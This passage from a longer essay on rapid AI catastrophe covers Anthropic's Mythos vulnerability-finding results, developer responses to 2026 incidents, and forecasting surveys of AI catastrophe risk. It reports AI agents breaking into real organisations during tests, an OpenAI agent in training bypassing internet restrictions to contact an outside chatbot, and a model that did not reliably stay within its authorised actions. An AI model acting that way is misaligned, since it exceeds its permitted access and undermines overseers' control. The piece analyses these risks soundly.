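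Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he relies on Anthropic's own records. The security expert Bruce Schneier is harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, where he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust data they can't check. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish details of unfixed flaws, but withholding them means outsiders can't verify its totals.

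The delay matters for Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. Suppose defenders use their head start to find 90 of 100 flaws, and an attacker later finds 50 of the same 100. If the defenders have fixed all 90, the attacker has five usable flaws on average. If they have fixed only nine, the attacker has about 45. Even a finished repair protects only the computers it is installed on, and attackers can study it to learn how to break into the others.

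Companies repaired their own software faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This fits Nielsen's observation that markets supply safety well when customers can see and immediately feel the harm, but poorly when it falls on third parties. Volunteers maintain code that large companies depend on, but often lack the staff and money to process thousands of reports. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes Anthropic's plan to shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

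By early October 2026, investigators had not traced any widely reported attack on the scale of NotPetya to a model like Mythos. Fixing flaws can't fully explain this, since most of the reported open-source flaws apparently remained unfixed. Restricted access to the strongest models probably helped, and criminals may have had little need for new methods while their old ones still worked. Six months is also a short time, and spies who break into a network usually try to keep it secret. The lack of such an attack is evidence against the fear that a model like Mythos would cause immediate chaos, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could use one without safeguards.

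### Did the year's warnings change anything?

The clearest warning incidents of 2026 came from the developers' own tests. After OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its agents, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

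Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies gave up some development time because of incidents that had caused limited harm. Warning incidents are supposed to prompt this kind of response, but Anthropic's came months after the first break-in.

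OpenAI's first pause did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

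The second response was stronger than the first, so OpenAI seems to have learned from the incidents. However, the pauses were voluntary and did not bind other developers. They were also possible only because the companies still controlled the computers that ran the models. A developer can't pause a model this way after publishing its weights.

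## How likely do forecasters think a rapid AI catastrophe is?

Researchers can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so they have asked people for their judgement. The answers differ enormously, partly because people disagree and partly because the surveys cover very different events.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to FRI's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 80 experts took part along with 89 superforecasters, people who had predicted events a year or two ahead unusually well. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for persuading others.

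The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, or about 820 million people today. That is a little below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and the time limit makes it a question about something quick. It covers only deaths, however, so it would count a catastrophe that left governments and supply systems working. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. FRI and Rose Hadshar report these median forecasts for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

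| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These figures are dated, because the forecasters stopped updating them a month before ChatGPT came out. Both groups thought catastrophe was several times more likely than extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent, higher than for AI, and the chance of them causing extinction at 0.074 per cent, much lower than for AI.

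Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. According to a comment on the EA Forum post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, forecasts of the chance of human extinction from AI this century ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37 per cent at the 95th. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

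Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on distant questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. Because 2100 is so far away, FRI had rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts put catastrophe by 2100 at 3 per cent instead of 12, but that was only five people, and being good at predicting other people's forecasts does not necessarily make someone good at predicting what AI will do.

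### How the forecasters have done since

By mid-2025 FRI could check forecasts on four of the tournament's questions about AI progress. Three concerned standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

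Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with views about risk by 2100, so these results do not show that the experts are right about catastrophe.

Faster AI progress would also explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster who answered raised the chance of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the median expert from 2 to 6 per cent. So even when they assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters were less worried than the experts had been without that assumption. They might have moved further if FRI had asked about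 AGI by 2030.

In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer panel of experts and superforecasters disagreed about what to count as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI would play a part in almost any route to mass death, while others saw large risks that had little to do with it. Two forecasters could agree exactly on how likely AI is to start a nuclear war by generating a false alarm, for example, and still report different risks from AI because only one of them counts that war as an AI catastrophe.

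Other surveys use a much lower bar for catastrophe than the tournament, which can make their results sound far more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they judged 18 of these at least 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. MIT Sloan explains that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. The Texas power failures of 2021 may have reached the financial threshold.

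### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If the yearly risk stayed at those levels for a decade, the total risk would be about 3 per cent and 14 per cent respectively.

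Most participants expected AI to reach that standard only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. They estimated the yearly risk in that world at 1.25 per cent, falling to 0.4 per cent if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. They would be less effective if capable models were freely available for anyone to modify.

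AI has now passed the virology test, but forecasters do not appear to have raised their estimate of the risk to 1.5 per cent. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a later survey of 77 forecasters, whose median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. Their question was slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys asked different people, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to treat "1.5 per cent if AI can do this" as a reliable prediction of what experts will believe once it can.

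The same forecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI. Their median guess was that 27 per cent of those with AI would complete the core tasks, and 12 per cent of those without it. The real figures were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent. Virologists did worst, with a median guess of 40 per cent for the AI group. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test about laboratory work, and then overestimated how much it would help beginners do the work.

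After the forecasters learned the experiment's results, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The results also narrowed the range of opinion, which months of argument in the tournament had failed to do.

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would fall far short of collapse. A catastrophe as the tournament defines it would kill more than 8,000 times as many.

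### Why the worried and the sceptical still disagree

FRI made a more determined attempt to settle the argument in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants read, debated and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

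At the start of the debate, the median worried participant gave a 25 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10 per cent. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI had started to get attention from politicians and the public.

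The event in question was far more extreme than a collapse. It meant either human extinction or at least a million years with a world population below one million or world GDP below $1 trillion. A collapse from which people recovered after 100,000 years would not have counted, so someone could side with the sceptics on this question and still think a rapid collapse fairly likely.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. In both groups, the median forecast was about a 90 per cent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking.

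They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long AI would then take to get far beyond people in every relevant area
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The third dispute, which RAND also examined, matters much less for collapse than for extinction. All four disputes reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

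Differences over timing explain a surprising amount of the gap. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Many of the sceptics thus expected much the same trouble but later, and that difference in timing is what matters for a rapid collapse.

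The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 did not meet that condition, because OpenAI could still switch its agents off.

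### Estimates built from steps

Another approach is to break the question into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive and give four answers. Science may prove too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. People may ban it. Such AI may exist but have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity. Or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

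P(destruction) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the chance that one protection fails, given that those before it have failed. If each protection has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance it is 0.01 per cent. The pessimist's answer is 6,561 times the optimist's, though they differ only ninefold about each protection.

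Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. To put it at 5 per cent or less, someone who is 80 per cent sure that scientific barriers or a ban will prevent powerful AI must also be at least 75 per cent sure that good goals or oversight would save humanity if it came anyway. The arithmetic is sound, but whether 75 per cent is too confident is a matter of judgement. Their estimate covers a few thousand years, and their definition of "destruction" also includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so the figure is not a forecast of rapid collapse.

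The five premises of the rapid-collapse argument work in the same way. If every premise has the same chance, given the ones before it, the results are:

| Chance of each premise | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% |

Lowering the probability of each premise from 0.8 to 0.7 roughly halves the final estimate, though few people could explain why they chose one number over the other. Lowering each from 0.8 to 0.3 divides the estimate by about 135.

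One common error makes the product too small. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will turn out to be far better than people at research and planning. If it does, each premise has a 95 per cent chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 25 per cent chance. Averaged over the two cases, each premise has a 60 per cent chance, and multiplying 0.6 by itself five times gives about 8 per cent. The right answer is

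0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 39%

In this example, the chance rises from 60 per cent for the first premise to about 80 per cent for the second, given the first, and over 90 per cent for each of the rest. People who estimate the steps one at a time can easily forget to make this adjustment. Estimates of whether protections will fail need it too, because whatever defeats one protection may defeat the others.

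Leaving out alternative routes to catastrophe also makes the risk look too small. Even a careful estimate of 3 per cent for one detailed scenario excludes the risk from other scenarios. If there were five independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent.

The opposite error is to leave out ways of surviving. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other survival stories, and a fifth protection with a 50 per cent chance of working would halve each of their totals. Multiplying the probabilities can also lead people to treat linked protections as independent, which makes the danger look smaller than it is. The two errors can therefore partly cancel out without anyone noticing.

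A forecaster's choice of method can affect the estimate more than the facts do. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, an EA Forum essay, reaches its figure by multiplying the probabilities of 11 claims. A year earlier, the same writer had estimated 3.38 per cent. The writer had since raised some of the individual probabilities but, more fundamentally, had dropped a bias correction that had cut the original estimate more than tenfold.

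### When nobody can check the answer

Forecasts of the end of civilisation can't be checked against a track record, and waiting will not provide one soon. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can look back over hundreds of days given a 10 per cent chance of rain and count how often it rained. The tournament's experts gave a 0.35 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01 per cent. If 2030 passes without one, the experts will have given that outcome a 99.65 per cent chance and the superforecasters 99.99 per cent, so we will learn little about which group's forecast was better.

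People are also bad at expressing very small chances. In a discussion of FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a commenter pointed out that when FRI asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably weaker among experts and superforecasters. Unless it is much weaker in those groups, the difference between 0.38 and 3 per cent means little.

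These numbers therefore can't establish how likely a rapid collapse is. They are more useful for showing what people would have to believe to hold a given estimate, and for comparing how the same person rates different risks. Some decisions don't need a precise figure. Both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the major risks. Even the superforecasters' estimate, a 2.13 per cent chance of at least 820 million deaths, implies an expected toll of more than 17 million, which is above the estimated toll of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021.

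Forecasters can also state in advance what evidence ought to change people's minds. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new laboratory trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. Their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Researchers can run that trial long before anyone learns whether the forecasts for 2100 were right.
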